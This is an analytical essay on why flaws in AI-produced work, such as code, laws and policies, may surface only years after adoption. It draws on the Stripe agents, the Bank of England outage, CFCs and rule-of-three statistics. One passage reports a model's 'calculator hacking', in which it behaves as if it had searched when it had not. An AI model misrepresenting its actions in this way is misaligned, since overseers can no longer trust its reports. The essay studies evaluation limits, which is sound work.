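# AI outputs whose quality becomes visible only long after people adopt them

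## Checking AI work before it is used

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now produce work that people rely on for years. Companies have them write software that handles payments, and a ministry could have one draft a tax law. Before such work is used, somebody normally reads it, tests it or asks an expert for an opinion. This inspection before use is enough for a great deal of work. A fluent reader will spot a bad translation, and testing will expose a program that crashes on ordinary input. Other faults are late flaws, meaning that nobody can observe their harm until well after adoption, the point at which people begin to rely on the work. A program may run well for three years and then fail when a bank it connects to changes its procedures. A tax law may bring in the expected revenue until companies learn how to avoid the tax. How well inspection protects people against late flaws is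 an open question, and the answer probably differs between a program and a law.

### Outputs and actions

An AI output is work that a system gives a person to use or discard. When an AI system acts by itself, nobody reviews its decision until it has taken effect. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, drew this distinction in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the passage, which describes two kinds of program that both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the data. An "agent" then carries out the action, while a "tool" displays it with its likely consequences and the alternatives that scored well, and lets the user decide what to do. Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible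 routes and shows the best one to a driver, who may ignore it.

An AI system can work independently through many steps and still leave the last one to a person. *Minions*, an account the payments company Stripe published in early 2026, describes a typical run of the coding agents it has built, which it calls minions. An engineer sets a task in a chat message. The agent then looks up documentation, edits files and runs tests without further interaction, on a machine cut off from the internet and from the live payment systems. It finishes by producing a pull request, a proposed change to the company's code that takes effect only when someone merges it.

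### How people judge outputs today

Some of the judging happens while developers are training the system, before the output exists. CeSIA's *Oversight*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, uses the term "training signal" for any input that guides an AI system's learning. This signal is easy to obtain for the board game Go, where the rules determine who won, but no rule determines whether a summary of an article is accurate, coherent and interesting. CeSIA calls such work a fuzzy task, meaning that it has no clear criteria of success and competent judges may disagree about it. For these tasks, developers rely on people's opinions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate the system's responses, and training then makes the system more likely to produce responses like those rated highly. The raters judge only the response in front of them, so someone who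 rates a proposed tax reform does so after reading it, without having lived under it.

Jan Leike, an AI alignment researcher, expects this method to stop working eventually. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he writes that AI progress lets systems take on increasingly hard tasks but does not let people reliably evaluate harder ones. He hopes to close this gap with scalable oversight, meaning methods, often using other AI systems, that help people judge work they could not judge unaided.

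Automated tests come next, where the work allows them. At Stripe, a first set of checks on an agent's code takes less than five seconds. A second stage selects relevant tests from more than three million. If some fail and no automatic repair exists, the agent gets only one chance to fix the failures and resubmit, because each full round takes time and money. Such tests are good at catching changes that break behavior that an earlier engineer thought to test, but they are little help in situations nobody foresaw.

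At Stripe, the engineer who gave an AI agent a task reads the result and, if it seems right, asks a second engineer to review it. More than a thousand changes a week were merged this way when Stripe first described the procedure, and InfoQ (2026) reported in March that the number had passed 1,300. People review all of these changes, which contain no human-written code. The figures count merged changes, so they give little indication of how well the code will hold up. Stripe says it runs agents unattended because developer attention is one of its scarcest resources, but reviewing the agents' work also takes attention.

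### The argument from inspection

The idea that an AI system is safer if people can look at its work first predates these products and arose in a debate about far more capable machines. The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted such machines into types in his book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 15*, a set of notes for a reading group on the book, summarises them. An oracle only answers questions, a genie carries out a command and then waits for the next, and a sovereign acts on its own in pursuit of goals that may be long-range. Arbital's *Oracle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, equates the genie with an AI that pursues a series of limited goals set by its user. A genie might offer a preview of what it is about to do. Bostrom also suggested that people who meant to confine a genie might do better to ask it for blueprints instead of actions. He did not think the order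 of safety among the types was obvious, partly because an obedient machine gives so much power to whoever commands it. Still, the limited types are appealing because their work can stop at a point where a person can reject it.

Karnofsky went further. He thought a highly general AI running as a tool would be "far more safe" than one running as an agent, chiefly because a program that only displays its calculations has no reason to trick anyone. This argument addresses deceit but not honest error, and Karnofsky allowed that a tool might misread a question and rank the wrong option first. A commenter under the post replied with a few lines of mock code in which a program works out how to bring about peace on earth, reports its leading action and prompts the user to press Enter. Two years later in the mock code, only crickets are left. The joke is unfair to Karnofsky, whose tool would also have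 listed the likely consequences, but it shows a weakness in his argument, because the user had every opportunity to inspect the proposal and still approved it.

The engineer Eric Drexler offers a later version, modelled on how large institutions run big projects. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he describes competing AI systems that propose plans and criticise one another's. People choose among the plans with AI advice and can discard any they dislike, while specialised systems carry out bounded tasks with fixed budgets. The scheme also relies on monitoring to reveal problems and on people revising plans as results come in, so those results must arrive in time to be useful.

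Neither Karnofsky nor Drexler sets the reasoning out in steps. To support the conclusion that inspection before use protects people, it seems to need four premises:

1. The output is complete before anyone relies on it.
2. A reviewer can then tell good work from bad.
3. What the review misses is rare or small.
4. What the review misses shows while people can still undo it.

The first premise separates an output from an action, and it seems the most likely of the four to be true. It holds better for a single document than for something people keep adding to.

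Most of the theoretical support is for the second. Leike argues that evaluating work is easier than producing it in many domains, and both he and CeSIA give everyday examples. A spectator who could never play professional football can see who is winning, and a customer can choose a smartphone without being able to build one. CeSIA adds Sudoku, which is much faster to check than to solve. The football spectator and the Sudoku checker can see everything they need when they judge. The smartphone example is weaker, because a buyer in the shop cannot see how the battery will perform in its third year. CeSIA also notes an exception in software. Checking that a program is secure against every attack can be harder than writing it, because the reviewer has to rule out every vulnerability an attacker could use.

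A preview of the consequences would help only up to a point with a battery whose fault appears in its third year. *Superintelligence 15* observes that the future is large and a conversation between a person and a machine is short, so the machine has to summarise. It can warn the user about a subtle fault only if it already has some indication that the fault would matter to them. If its model of what people value is wrong, and it cannot identify where, the summary will omit the fault and the user will approve.

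Premises 3 and 4 are a fallback for when review fails, and either can partly make up for the other. People tolerate frequent faults in a phone app because the faults are obvious and an update removes them. They can also tolerate a permanent fault if it is trivial. A large fault that stays hidden until people can no longer back out is dangerous, and the argument holds only if such faults are very rare.

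### Human work also fails late

Human work also has flaws that take years to appear. People have always written laws that backfired after a decade and programs with errors that went unnoticed for years, and researchers have spent whole careers on ideas that came to nothing. Societies cope by amending the laws, patching the programs and funding other research. If AI work has late flaws about as often as human work does, and the same repairs are available, those flaws pose no special problem.

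A payment system failure shows how strong this objection is. Banks settle large sterling payments through the Bank of England's Real-Time Gross Settlement system (RTGS), which handled £133.9 trillion of them in 2014. On 20 October that year, it stopped for about nine hours. Deloitte's *Independent Review of RTGS Outage on 20 October 2014* (2015) traced the failure to a change made the previous weekend, when staff transferred one bank's membership of a payment scheme to another bank. The Bank regarded the job as routine, but it involved deleting a member, which was unusual, as well as adding one, which was not. The deletion triggered an undiscovered design defect in one process, which triggered two more defects in a second process. All three had entered the system five to eighteen months before the outage, through upgrades made between April 2013 and May 2014, one of which was meant to provide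 a back-up in case the main system failed.

Testing had missed the defects three times: when programmers made the upgrades, during the weekend of the membership change, and in the last checks before the system opened on Monday. The second premise therefore failed in ordinary human work, at an institution with every reason to be careful. But the fourth held. Monitoring picked up the error at 06:02, two minutes after opening. Staff reconciled the accounts, corrected the data and kept the system open until eight in the evening, by which time it had settled every payment submitted that day, worth £289.3 billion. In a Law Society survey, 30 per cent of the solicitors said that their clients' house purchases did not complete until the next day or later, though the survey had only 157 responses and Deloitte warns against treating it as representative. By 2015 the Bank had settled nine compensation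 claims for a total of about £4,060 (Bank of England, 2015).

The RTGS outage supports the objection by showing that a late flaw in critical software can be survivable. But it is a single, favourable case, because the system visibly stopped and the people on duty could work out what had happened. An error that misdirected a few pence per payment without stopping the system would not have alerted them at 06:02 as the outage did. Deloitte also found that the system had become more complex while the testing had not kept up, and that the repair took longer because staff had no prepared procedure for it. Both findings matter if AI increases the volume of new code faster than the number of people who understand it. Whether AI does so in a way that produces more late flaws is an empirical question that one outage cannot settle.

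A human baseline could settle whether a fault is more common in AI work, provided that the same method is used to find the fault in comparable human work. If researchers use a scanner to find errors in AI-written code and compare the total with the errors that customers reported in human-written code, the difference may come entirely from the scanner. Each kind of output needs this comparison wherever data exist. Software leaves records that make it possible. For policies and institutions, human performance may be hard to measure and may set a rather low standard. Leike guesses that people are bad at evaluating the most complex work, and that this is part of the reason so many human institutions drift from their purpose.

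### Four outputs and what it takes to approve them

Four examples make the premises easier to test. Only the first is close to something that companies already do.

If a payments company had AI agents rewrite its core system, Stripe's practice suggests that reviewers would approve the work one change at a time. There would be no single approval in which engineers tested the whole new version, read its code, looked for security holes and had compliance staff confirm that it met the company's duties to banks and regulators. Stripe's code runs to hundreds of millions of lines and handles well over $1 trillion in payments a year. At the 1,300 changes a week given in the second part of Stripe's account, reviewers would approve about 67,000 a year. Each change is complete when a reviewer sees it, but the system as a whole never is, and no reviewer signs off on it.

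Suppose a public funder of medical research asks an AI system for a ten-year plan on dementia. The plan recommends which hypotheses to fund, in what order, and how many doctoral places to give each. A panel of scientists would check that the cited studies exist and support the claims, that the proposed trials are big enough to detect an effect, and that the budget adds up. They would then compare the plan with rival proposals and vote. Leike believes that academic research is easier to evaluate than to produce, but he is talking about completed research, and the panel has to judge research that nobody has done yet. It also has to judge the hypotheses that the plan leaves out, and if those go unfunded, the panel may never learn whether they were right.

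More people would check a tax reform. Suppose a finance ministry has an AI system draft a bill that changes how companies deduct the cost of new machinery, and forecast its effects on investment and revenue. Lawyers would check the draft against existing law. Economists would rerun the forecast under different assumptions, a parliamentary committee would question them about it, and the legislature would vote. All of them could do their jobs well and still be wrong about how companies will respond, which matters most. Leike uses economic policy as his example when he doubts whether people have a good system for telling what is good, and his own answer is "I don't know".

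The last case is a government that is setting up a regulator for online lenders and has an AI system write its founding rules. The rules cover who appoints the board and for how long, when inspectors may enter a firm, how large a fine can be, who hears appeals, and whether the money comes from taxes or from a levy on the lenders. Approving them would require a legal review, a public consultation and an act of parliament. Careful readers could find a gap in the inspection powers or an ineffective appeals process. They could also see that a levy makes the regulator depend on the firms it supervises. They could not tell whether that would make the regulator timid, because the outcome depends on people who have not been appointed yet and on lenders who will look for weaknesses in the rules from the day they take effect.

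## Why the quality of some outputs cannot be seen at adoption

### Search, experience and credence goods

Economists sort goods by when a buyer can tell how good they are. In 1970, Phillip Nelson distinguished search qualities, which a buyer can judge before paying, from experience qualities, which a buyer learns about only by using the product. *Advertising as Information* (Nelson, 1974) illustrates search qualities with the style of a dress and experience qualities with the taste of canned tuna. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, which a buyer may be unable to judge even after using them. Car repairs are the usual example. If a car runs after a mechanic replaces the engine, the owner knows the fault is gone, but *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) points out that he cannot tell whether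 a small adjustment would have worked just as well. The paper also cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a doctor's relative.

Nelson's terms describe qualities, so one output can have qualities of several kinds. For the online-lending regulator, the inspection powers are a search quality and the speed of appeals is an experience quality. People may never learn whether different funding would have made the regulator bolder.

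The scheme fits outputs with late flaws badly in other ways. The main power Nelson's buyer has over experience goods is to stop buying them. Her best strategy is to try a few brands and keep the one she likes most, and a bad choice wastes only a tin of tuna. A country cannot choose a constitution by trying four of them. A payments company that discovers a fault in its core software after eight years will have built other programs on top of it, which makes the software hard to replace.

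With credence goods, which seem a closer comparison, the seller knows something that the buyer does not, and the danger is fraud. According to Dulleck and Kerschbamer, every earlier model of these markets assumed either that customers can verify which treatment they received or that a liability rule protects them from an inadequate one. Neither verification nor liability helps much with a flaw that appears late. A company can check every line of code that an AI system gave it and still not know how the code will age, and the system's developer may know no more. Liability might encourage the developer to look harder for such flaws, but it cannot help with those that nobody can detect yet.

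The economists' classification also assumes that only the buyer's experience matters. Some products satisfy the buyer but harm other people.

### Five causes of invisibility

Latency, the time between adoption and the first observable harm, is the simplest reason people cannot see a fault in time. Suppose an AI system writes a billing program whose transaction counter has room for ten years of business. Every invoice is correct until the counter fills up. Latency alone does not prevent a reviewer from finding the fault, since anyone who reads the line that sets the counter's size and knows how many invoices the company sends can work out roughly when the program will fail.

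Diffuse harm is spread so thinly that no single case reveals it. Suppose an AI system drafts national dietary advice, and following it raises the yearly rate of a common illness from 100 to 101 cases per 10,000 people. A doctor with 2,000 patients would expect 20 cases in a normal year and 20.2 under the new advice, while chance alone typically moves her count by four or five. In a country of 60 million, the same advice causes 6,000 extra cases a year. Chance would typically move the national total of 600,000 by only about 800, so a national register could reveal the increase if one were kept and if other influences on the illness stayed roughly constant.

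Other harm does not exist until many people adopt the output. One investor who follows an AI system's trading rule affects hardly anyone else, but if half the market follows it, they may all try to sell on the same afternoon. A large enough trial would detect the bad dietary advice, because it harms people from the start. A trial of the trading rule with a hundred investors would not detect the harm, however carefully the researchers ran it, because so few investors would not cause it.

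An output can also be right at adoption and become wrong when its surroundings change. The change may be unrelated to the output, as when a bank alters the procedures a program relies on, or it may be a response to the output, as when companies learn to avoid a tax. If a ministry rewrites the law to stop them, the companies may find another way to avoid the tax.

The last cause is the lack of a comparison. If an economy grows by 2 per cent a year after a tax reform, nobody can observe how fast it would have grown under the old law. Over time, people will see a counter fill up and may see a market crash, but waiting does not give them this comparison. A car repair is a credence good for the same reason. To judge it, the owner would need an identical car that had received the cheaper repair.

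### A reviewer who knows nothing of the future

How much inspection can reveal depends even more on whether the fault is already in the output. A hidden defect, like the one in the billing counter, is present at adoption, and a good enough reviewer could find it by studying the output. Response-dependent harm, such as that done by a tax that companies learn to avoid, depends on how people or the world later react, so a reviewer cannot tell from the output alone whether it will occur.

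A reviewer who understood everything in an output but knew nothing of the future would find the counter in the billing program. She would also have found the three defects behind the Bank of England's 2014 outage, since the system already allowed staff to delete a member. She could not know that a bank will change its procedures in three years, but she could see that a program relies on the present procedures and note this as a condition for the program to work. A large program may depend on thousands of such conditions. Even with a complete list of them, the company would not know which one is going to fail.

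Someone reviewing an AI-drafted constitution would notice two articles that contradict each other, or a missing rule for replacing a president who dies in office. Suppose the text also lets the president rule by decree for sixty days in an emergency. The reviewer knows exactly what the clause permits, but how often presidents will use it depends on their ambitions and on what courts and voters will tolerate. If she knows some history, she can estimate this from how presidents elsewhere have used similar powers, but the estimate may be poor if the country is unusual.

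People's reactions have causes too, so someone who knew enough about the politicians might predict how they would react, and the difference could be seen as only one of degree. But she would then be studying the politicians as well as the constitution. Politicians can also read her forecast and act differently because of it, whereas predicting when a counter will fill up does not change the date.

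With a chemical, the answer depends on how much she knows about the present world. If she understands only the molecule, she can tell what would break it apart and what the pieces would react with, but not whether it will ever meet those conditions. If she also understands the atmosphere, she can work out where the molecule will go and what it will do there. The main unknown is then how much of it people will release. Her verdict is still conditional, but on far less than her verdict on the constitution.

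### Could a check in 1930 have found the harm from chlorofluorocarbons?

Around 1930, the engineer Thomas Midgley helped develop chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon, as coolants for refrigerators. The coolants then in use were flammable, corrosive and toxic, sometimes fatally, and people judged CFCs a safe replacement because they reacted with almost nothing. According to Visionlearning's *Scientific Research*, Freon, the best-known brand, had 15 per cent of the refrigerant market by 1938, and annual sales of aerosol cans that used CFCs had reached 2.3 billion by 1968.

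The stability that made CFCs safe in a kitchen made them dangerous elsewhere. Sunlight near the ground does not break them up, and they barely dissolve in water, so rain does not remove them. They drift upwards until, more than 20 kilometres above the ground, they meet ultraviolet light of a kind that never reaches the surface. The light splits off a chlorine atom, which attacks ozone, the gas that shields living things from much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. Two reactions follow:

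Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The first destroys an ozone molecule. The second frees the chlorine atom, which can then destroy another.

The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published this explanation in 1974. They estimated that the two main CFCs last 40 to 150 years in the atmosphere, which was alarming because the gases would keep building up for decades. If people release a gas at a steady rate, the amount in the air grows until as much breaks down each year as people add. The air then holds the yearly release multiplied by the gas's average lifetime. In the early 1970s, the air held about five years' worth of CFC production, so a lifetime of 40 to 150 years implied an eventual total 8 to 30 times as large, even if production never grew again. Molina and Rowland gave a range of 10 to 30 times. The harm was therefore delayed and large. It was also diffuse, because a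 slightly thinner ozone layer exposes everyone below it to a little more radiation.

Nobody could have made this calculation in 1930. According to a University at Albany timeline, researchers found in the early 1960s that the amount of ozone in the atmosphere made sense only if some catalyst was destroying it. Paul Crutzen identified one such process, involving nitrogen oxides, in 1969, and Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone suggested in 1973 that chlorine could also act as a catalyst. Researchers also needed to know that CFCs were building up. James Lovelock had measured one of them in the air in 1971, on a voyage from England to Antarctica. In his Nobel lecture, Rowland (1995) recalled wondering whether chemists knew enough to predict what would become of this new molecule.

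By 1973, people knew enough to reach the right answer, but knowledge alone did not lead them to it. When Lovelock published his measurements that year, he wrote that CFCs posed "no conceivable hazard". He took their stability as a sign of safety, while Rowland and Molina asked where such a stable gas would end up. *A Mystery Solved*, from the Lawrence Hall of Science, reports that Lovelock later found his statement to be completely wrong.

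Whether a check in 1930 could have found the harm therefore depends on who is checking. The relevant chemistry of the molecule and the stratosphere was the same in 1930 as in 1974, so a reviewer who understood both would have found the danger. In that sense, it was a hidden defect. But a real reviewer would have missed it, even with every book and instrument available in 1930. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a collection of historical case studies, distinguishes costly consequences that nobody could have foreseen from cases in which people ignored warnings. The harm from CFCs seems to have been unforeseeable until at least the 1960s.

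A reviewer in 1930 could still have asked where the gas went when a refrigerator leaked, but nobody knew. Asking would have exposed a gap in knowledge without revealing any harm, and it is hard to say what a manufacturer should have done next. The existing coolants sometimes killed people, and a ban on every stable substance whose fate was unknown would have blocked harmless ones too. The sensible course was probably to sell the new coolant and return to the question as production grew and instruments improved. The introduction of spray cans, which release their gas by design, would have been a good time to ask again.

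The 1974 prediction was incomplete. Molina and Rowland considered only reactions between gases and acknowledged that almost nothing was known about reactions on particles. In 1985, Joe Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported the ozone hole, a large loss of ozone over Antarctica. Chemistry on the surfaces of polar clouds was important to the explanation. According to RealClimate, a climate science website, Susan Solomon and colleagues proposed this chemistry in 1986, and NASA's field work the following year provided definitive evidence that chlorine was responsible.

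Schummer (2020), in *The Chemical Prediction of Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*, presents the 1974 prediction as a moral model of how scientists can foresee hazards. The prediction came eleven years before the report of the ozone hole, but about forty years after CFCs came into use. Governments were also slow to act. The University of Leicester's *Ozone and CFC's* dates the American ban on CFC propellants to 1978 and a voluntary European limit on production to 1979. Countries agreed on an international protocol to control emissions only in September 1987, according to *This Week's Citation Classic* (1987). Molina and Rowland had warned that any effect on ozone would keep growing for some time after people first observed it, because gas already released would still be rising. The argument from inspection depends on missed faults becoming visible while people can still undo them. Once people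 saw the harm from CFCs, they could stop adding to it, but they could not remove the gas already released.

### Hard tasks, sabotage and bad luck

A task can be hard to judge even when the evidence of its quality is available at adoption. A 400-page mathematical proof may take referees years to check, but everything that bears on its correctness is on the page when the author finishes. When a task is fuzzy, judges may never agree on how well it was done. Simple outputs can also have flaws that appear only after adoption. Any accountant can understand a one-line rule that lets companies deduct the full cost of a machine in the year they buy it, but its effect on investment may take years to appear. Difficulty and delay overlap when a defect stays hidden because the output is too complex for anyone to read properly.

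Sabotage can look exactly like an accidental flaw that appears late. Somebody could plant code in a payment system that lets thieves in on a chosen date, and the system would pass every test until then. But the saboteur knows about the fault and has a motive for planting it, so investigators can look for evidence of knowledge and motive that an accidental flaw would not leave. Sabotage is therefore much closer than an accidental flaw to the case of the dishonest mechanic in the credence goods literature.

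Bad luck is hard to separate from bad quality because only one future happens. A decision's quality depends on how well it would do across all the futures that people had reason to expect, weighted by their likelihood. Suppose an AI system designs a flood barrier to withstand any flood smaller than one with a 1 in 200 chance of occurring each year. The chance that water comes over the top at least once in thirty years is 1 − 0.995³⁰, or about 14 per cent, so a flood in year twelve would not prove that the design was bad.

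Whether a flood barrier fails is still evidence about the quality of its design. Suppose an engineer thinks there is an even chance that the AI system made a mistake and that the barrier will fail in a 1-in-50-year flood. Such a barrier has a 45 per cent chance of failing within thirty years. If it fails in that time, she should raise her estimate that the design was faulty from 50 to about 77 per cent. If it doesn't, she should lower her estimate only to 39 per cent. Even a long record without failures can leave considerable doubt about an output whose failures are rare.

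Imagining the same adoption repeated many times can help show whether a bad outcome was due to chance. A sound flood barrier would hold in most of the repetitions, so if one failed, the people behind it were unlucky. CFCs, released in the same quantities, would have damaged the ozone layer every time, even though people in 1930 had good reason to think they were safe.

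## How much a check before use can detect

Chance affects inspection as well as outcomes. A company can test a harmful product on a few thousand people and see nothing wrong because none of them happened to suffer the harm.

The chance that a test reveals at least one case is 1 minus the chance that everybody in it escapes. If each of n people has the same chance r of suffering the harm during the test, and they do not affect one another, the chance of at least one case is:

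1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

Suppose an AI system writes a program that advises people on combining their medicines, and its advice puts one user in 10,000 in hospital each year. A company tries the program on 3,000 users for a year. The chance that at least one of them goes to hospital because of the advice is 1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 26 per cent. If the company then releases the program to 50 million people, the same flaw would cause about 5,000 admissions a year. The company would have needed about 30,000 users in its test for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a case.

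Even that is optimistic, because it assumes that somebody recognises the case when it occurs. If the program causes a reaction that doctors otherwise never see, one admission may be enough to alert them. If it slightly raises the rate of a common illness, like the dietary advice in the earlier example, the company has to compare users with non-users. It would need almost 16 million people in each group to have a four in five chance of detecting a rise from 100 to 101 cases per 10,000 at the usual statistical threshold.

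### When a test finds nothing

Under the rule of three, a harm that affected none of the n people in a test could still have a true rate as high as 3/n. A clean result among 3,000 people therefore allows a rate of 1 in 1,000, which is ten times the rate in the example and would mean 50,000 admissions a year among 50 million users. The limit is the rate at which a test would have a 5 per cent chance of finding no cases. Solving (1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05 gives r ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who claimed no deaths or complications in their series of keyhole operations.

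The rule gives an upper limit, and the best estimate is lower. After 3,000 harmless trials, someone who began by treating every possible rate as equally likely would estimate a rate of about 1 in 3,000. Another standard starting point, the Jeffreys prior, gives about 1 in 6,000. Both are meant to be neutral, yet the first implies twice as many admissions as the second. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns of such conflicts and recommends using whatever is already known, which for the medicines program might be how often pharmacists make the same mistake.

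Developers of AI systems face this problem on a much larger scale. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) observe in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a typical evaluation uses hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in use process billions a day. Some queries are riskier than others, so the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the chance that query i produces one.

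They work around the small sample by measuring near misses. For each query, they estimate how likely the model was to give a harmful answer, even when it gave none, and they extrapolate from the ten riskiest queries to a much larger number. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. These forecasts are rough, but far more informative than a count of zero harmful answers would have been.

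OpenAI has tried to make the test more like real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an older model, had the new model write the next reply, and graded the results. They could expect to detect a new kind of misbehaviour if it occurred in about 0.003 per cent of conversations, the limit the rule of three gives for 100,000 conversations without a case. They acknowledge that a simulation of 1 million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. The chance of seeing it would be just under 10 per cent.

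Williams and colleagues also compared their forecasts with what happened after release. For misbehaviours whose frequency changed by at least half, they correctly predicted the direction of the change 84 per cent of the time. Their largest error for the model GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of this error to differences between the simulation and the live system, which a larger sample would not have removed.

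Both studies evaluate each reply as soon as the model produces it. Neither follows the people who acted on the replies, so neither measures flaws that appear only later.

### When a test ends too soon

If a harm takes longer to appear than the test lasts, watching users during the test cannot detect it, however many users there are. In a longer test, only the time after the latency has passed is useful. Suppose the medicines program starts to do harm only after nine months of use, and then at the same yearly rate as before. Watching three thousand users for a year now provides 750 useful user-years instead of 3,000, and the chance of seeing a case falls from 26 per cent to about 7. If the harm starts after thirteen months, the chance is zero.

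A total in user-years can therefore be misleading. A company in a hurry might test the program on 36,000 people for one month and report the same 3,000 user-years, but it could not detect either of these harms.

Drug regulators must decide how long to test a drug as well as how many people to test it on. The European Medicines Agency's *Population Exposure* (1995) sets out an international guideline, E1, for drugs taken long-term for conditions that are not life-threatening. It says that most side effects first appear within a few months, but that some serious ones may appear only after six. It therefore asks companies to treat 300 to 600 patients for six months and at least 100 for a year. For some products, a year is much too short. The National Academies' *Safe Medical Devices for Children* (2006) points out that a device can alter a child's development in ways that take years to show.

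A check before use has zero chance of detecting a delayed harm if it has to wait for the harm to happen. An engineer can avoid the wait by running ten years of invoices through a billing program in an afternoon and watching its counter fill up, but nobody can speed up a child's development or companies' response to a tax.

### What approval tells us

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs. Fifty have an early flaw, which a reviewer could see before use, 50 have a late flaw, which shows only long after adoption, and 900 are sound. The reviewers catch 80 per cent of the early flaws and none of the late ones, and they never reject sound work. They reject 40 outputs and approve 960, of which 10 have an early flaw and 50 have a late one. The review therefore lowers the share of flawed outputs from 10 per cent to about 6.3 per cent, and about 83 per cent of the remaining flaws are late ones.

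In symbols, if e is the share of outputs with an early-visible flaw, d the chance of catching it, and l the share with a late flaw, the flawed share of approved outputs is:

(e(1 − d) + l) / (1 − ed)

The percentages are invented, but the formula shows what better reviewers can achieve. If they caught every early-visible flaw, 5.3 per cent of approved outputs would still be flawed, all of them with late flaws. Late flaws are slightly more common among approved outputs than among all outputs, 5.2 per cent compared with 5, because none of the 40 rejected outputs had one. False alarms raise the flawed share of approved outputs. If the reviewers rejected a tenth of the sound outputs along with those 40, the share would be 6.9 per cent.

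These results depend heavily on the assumption that no output has both kinds of flaw, but careless work may well have both. If half the outputs with a late flaw also had an early-visible one, and the totals stayed the same, the same reviewers would leave late flaws in 3.1 per cent of approved outputs instead of 5.2. When they rejected an output for its early-visible flaw, they would also keep out the late flaw they couldn't see. An early indicator, something measurable soon that stands in for a later outcome, relies on a similar connection between what is visible now and what matters later.

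### The harm that gets through

How much damage an undetected flaw does depends on how widely people use the output and for how long. To estimate the harm that gets through, multiply the chance of an undetected flaw (u) by the harm per adopter per year (h), the number of adopters (N) and the years until people find the flaw and withdraw the output (T):

expected harm = u × h × N × T

If the medicines program has a 5.2 per cent chance of a late flaw, and that flaw would harm 1 in 10,000 of its 50 million users each year for four years, the expected harm is a little over 1,000 hospital admissions. This is an average over many such programs. Most would cause no admissions, and about one in nineteen would cause 20,000.

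Inspection mainly changes u. A reviewer can sometimes lower h too, for example by requiring the program to send users to a pharmacist before they change a dose. A reviewer can also shorten T by listing what to monitor after release. But N depends mostly on how fast people adopt the output, and T depends mostly on whether anyone is monitoring its effects and how easily users can stop using it. Delaying wider adoption gives people time to find a flaw while N is small, but it also delays the benefits.

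Because the terms multiply, halving T cuts the harm from late flaws as much as halving their number would. Catching the last few early-visible flaws may achieve much less. If those flaws do harm at the same yearly rate but users notice them within a month, the ones reviewers missed would add about four admissions to the average of 1,000. But early-visible flaws can be more severe, and inspection is most valuable against those that are. A program that recommends a lethal dose, for example, can kill many people within a month.

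The expression is too simple for some outputs. It assumes that the harm to each adopter does not depend on the number of adopters, which is false for a trading rule that causes a crash only when half the market follows it. It also leaves out harm that continues after people withdraw the output, just as CFCs continued to destroy ozone after governments restricted them. If the harm begins only after a delay, T should exclude the years of delay, but adoption may grow during them.

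People can also easily misuse the expression by entering a worst case for every term. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining limits from the rule of three gives an overly pessimistic result, because the chance that the true rate exceeds the combined limit is lower than the intended 5 per cent. Suppose a company tests two parts of a program separately on 3,000 users each and sees no harm. Adding the two limits gives a combined limit of 2 in 1,000. But if every rate was equally likely beforehand, the chance that the true combined rate is that high is less than 2 per cent. Best estimates are safer inputs, as long as people also consider how bad the result could be.

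### What happened to approved drugs

Drug approval lets us compare this arithmetic with experience, because the checks before approval are demanding and regulators record many of the problems that emerge later. Under the European Medicines Agency's guideline, companies should give a new drug for long-term use to about 1,500 people in total before approval. The guideline states that this is not expected to characterise side effects that occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients.

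The number of people who take a medicine before its approval varies widely. Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues (2026), in *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval*, counted the people who had received each of 498 new medicines before the European Union approved it between 2011 and 2023. The table applies the two formulas above to their medians. It assumes that the harm would appear during the study, which overstates what the studies could detect, since the counts include people who took a single dose.

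| People who received the product | Rate that zero cases cannot rule out | Chance of seeing a harm to 1 person in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (one-year minimum in the E1 guideline) | 1 in 33 | 1% |
| 333 (median for rare-disease medicines) | 1 in 111 | 3% |
| 1,787 (median for other medicines) | about 1 in 600 | 16% |
| 9,772 (median for vaccines) | about 1 in 3,300 | 62% |

The typical number has also fallen. Bouwman and colleagues found a median of about 1,900 people for medicines approved in 2011 and generally fewer than 900 from 2017 onwards. This may be partly because more new medicines are for rare diseases or narrow groups of patients, in which case N is smaller too.

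In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) studied the 222 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved from 2001 through 2010. They followed the drugs until February 2017 and found later safety events for 71, or 32 per cent. Among the affected drugs, the median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years. According to the trade publication Drug Discovery Trends, most clinical trials involve fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less.

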